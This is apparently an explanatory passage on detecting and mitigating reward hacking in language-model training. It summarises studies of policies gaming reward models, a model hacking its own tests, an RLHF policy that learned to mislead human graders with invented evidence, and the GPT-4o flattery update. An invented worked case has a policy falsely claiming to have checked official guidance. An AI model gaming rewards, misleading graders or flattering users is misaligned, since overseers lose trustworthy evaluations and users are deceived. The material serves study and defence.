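*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks: replying to patients in counselling conversations and writing short stories. One version trained on a reward model's score alone. For the other, a language model read 32 outputs every five steps and proposed penalties for patterns that seemed to earn undeserved reward. A judge then checked every output and deducted 0.5 for each penalty the output triggered. The table gives the reward model's score before deductions.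 "Late" means the average over steps 150 to 200, the end of the run.

| Task and training | Late reward-model score | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policies trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model but higher on outside benchmarks. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually opened with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

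The figures also help in choosing between returning to an earlier checkpoint and repairing the reward. In counselling, returning to the ordinary run's best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 points, while training with penalties gained 0.45. That checkpoint was selected by its score on the same benchmark, so the score is probably a little too high. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised policy, but that policy still led when Kimi K3 judged instead.

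Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the known exploits. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly in different ways, although the two reward models were about equally accurate on test data.

With agents, developers can close the loophole and run the same tasks again. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that securing the test environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success stayed at about 83%, so the exploits had evidently contributed little to the success rate. But in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a small model, Phi-4-mini, trained with write access to its tests and ended up hacking 99.9% of the time. It correctly solved only 1.2% of the programming problems, so almost none of its apparent success was real.

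How often an exploit occurs doesn't determine how much it helps. In the planted games Roth and colleagues built, opening the hidden solution reliably raised win rates, but models gained little or nothing from exploiting some of the bugs. A report should therefore give both the exploit's rate and its effect. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that the report should state the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

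Developers also have to test the repair. For code, a new test fixes an exploitable task only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote for this purpose rejected the reference solution. A judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Deducting reward for detected hacks can work if the detector is accurate. When Khalifa and colleagues did this in Countdown-Code, the rate of correct solutions recovered and kept improving.

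### Testing the people who judge the answers

Human judgement is the reference for most of these tests, since intended quality usually means what informed people would want. But people can also be wrong, and training may make their mistakes more common. If graders accept right answers with probability A and wrong ones with probability W, then

approval = accuracy × A + (1 − accuracy) × W

Suppose accuracy is 50% and graders accept 80% of right answers. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 45% to 70%, approval rises from 62.5% to 75% with no change in accuracy.

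In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with people. In one task, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models, one built for the task and one built from general chat preferences. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and earned reward if they passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward to imitate human graders, who tended to write only a few simple tests.

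The researchers then sampled 250 questions per task and had people judge answers from before and after training. The graders did not know which model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code.

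| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the graders did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

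The graders were as careful after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds instead of 540). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of them made more errors on the trained model's answers. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong choices and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less.

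*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) later examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models did not see the story at all, so the policy could only learn to sound right. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

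Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They blame the missing text for the original reward hacking, but the change of model or the added reasoning may have mattered too. In a control experiment that removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

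In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers argue that many training systems cut long inputs short. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate supervisors who lack time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice. Its results with human evaluators still show that a flawed training setup can produce a policy whose errors people accept more often. These results are poor evidence of how often or how strongly ordinary preference training has this effect.

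Counting how often each option was chosen would have given an early warning. The baseline checkpoint chose option B 88.5% of the time, and the trained policies chose the same letter in nearly every answer. A pattern like that is a reason to check exactly what text the policy and the scorer receive.

To test their own graders, developers can take 100 questions that experts, working without a time limit, confirm both checkpoints got wrong. They then mix these wrong answers with right ones and give them to the usual graders. A test of this size can detect an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured, because a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 65% is about 3.5 standard errors. If acceptance rises from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, the graders need more time, better sources or more expertise before their approval can support a release.

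### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, shows that a team can make the wrong decision despite having the right warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

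The update generally did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in normal use. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had added the same ratings to the training reward for this update. The test therefore shared part of the reward's bias, and a policy that had learned to collect approval would do well on both.

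OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but it had no release evaluation for flattery and had not explicitly told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good numbers and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a flawed version could reach many people within a few days.

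OpenAI then added flattery evaluations to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and consider an opt-in trial phase before release.

The change to blocking rules is probably the most important, because the testers' concern had reached the people making the decision. But a vague concern still needs a follow-up test. Before release, developers could write 200 prompts in which users state a false belief or a bad plan, and count how often the old and new models endorse it.

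### A worked case

The remedy depends partly on when the exploit appeared. If the real gain came first, an earlier checkpoint may have the gain without the exploit. If both appeared together, developers have to repair the reward and retrain.

All figures in this example are invented. A team uses a reward model to train a policy to answer questions about consumer rights. The team plans to test the policy at steps 400 and 800 on 1,200 held-out questions with exact answers. It will compare the two checkpoints with each other and each with the baseline. With three comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.39 standard errors.

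A team member reads the highest-scoring outputs from step 800 and notices that many end with a claim to have checked the answer against official guidance. The policy has no search tool, so the claim is false. The team counts the outputs that contain this claim at each checkpoint and tests its usual graders on answers known to be wrong.

| Checkpoint | Average reward | Outputs with the claim | Held-out accuracy | Wrong answers accepted by graders |
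|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 | 1% | 62.0% | 34% |
| Step 400 | 2.40 | 2% | 65.5% | 35% |
| Step 800 | 2.90 | 55% | 62.5% | 60% |

Accuracy rose and then fell, but it would have looked flat if the team had tested only the baseline and the final checkpoint. Between the baseline and step 400, 110 items improved and 68 worsened, a gain of 3.1 standard errors. Between steps 400 and 800, 60 improved and 96 worsened, a loss of 2.9 standard errors. The team read those 96 answers and found that the marking program had misread four of them. Correcting these reduced the loss to 2.6 standard errors, which was still over the threshold.

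Next, the team deletes the claim from 200 outputs, and their average score drops by 0.8. Deleting another sentence of the same length lowers it by 0.1, so the claim adds about 0.7. Between steps 400 and 800, the share of outputs containing the claim rose by 53 percentage points, which accounts for 0.53 × 0.7 ≈ 0.37 of the 0.50 rise in reward. Before step 400, the claim accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.40 rise.

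The extra training could still have lowered accuracy by causing forgetting. To check, the team returns to step 400 and trains for another 400 steps with a repaired reward, which deletes the claim before scoring an answer. This time the reward rises by only 0.14, the claim stays at 2%, and accuracy is 65.8%. Extra training alone doesn't seem to cause forgetting, so the exploit more likely caused the earlier drop in accuracy, though one rerun isn't enough to prove it.

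The team rejects step 800 and rolls back to step 400, because the repaired run has no measurable advantage over step 400. The held-out scores influenced that choice, so the team compares step 400 with the baseline again on 600 questions it had kept in reserve. Step 400 does better on 58 of them and worse on 35, a gain of 3.8 percentage points, or 2.4 standard errors. The team releases step 400 with a filter that deletes the remaining false claims, and keeps the repaired reward for the next run.
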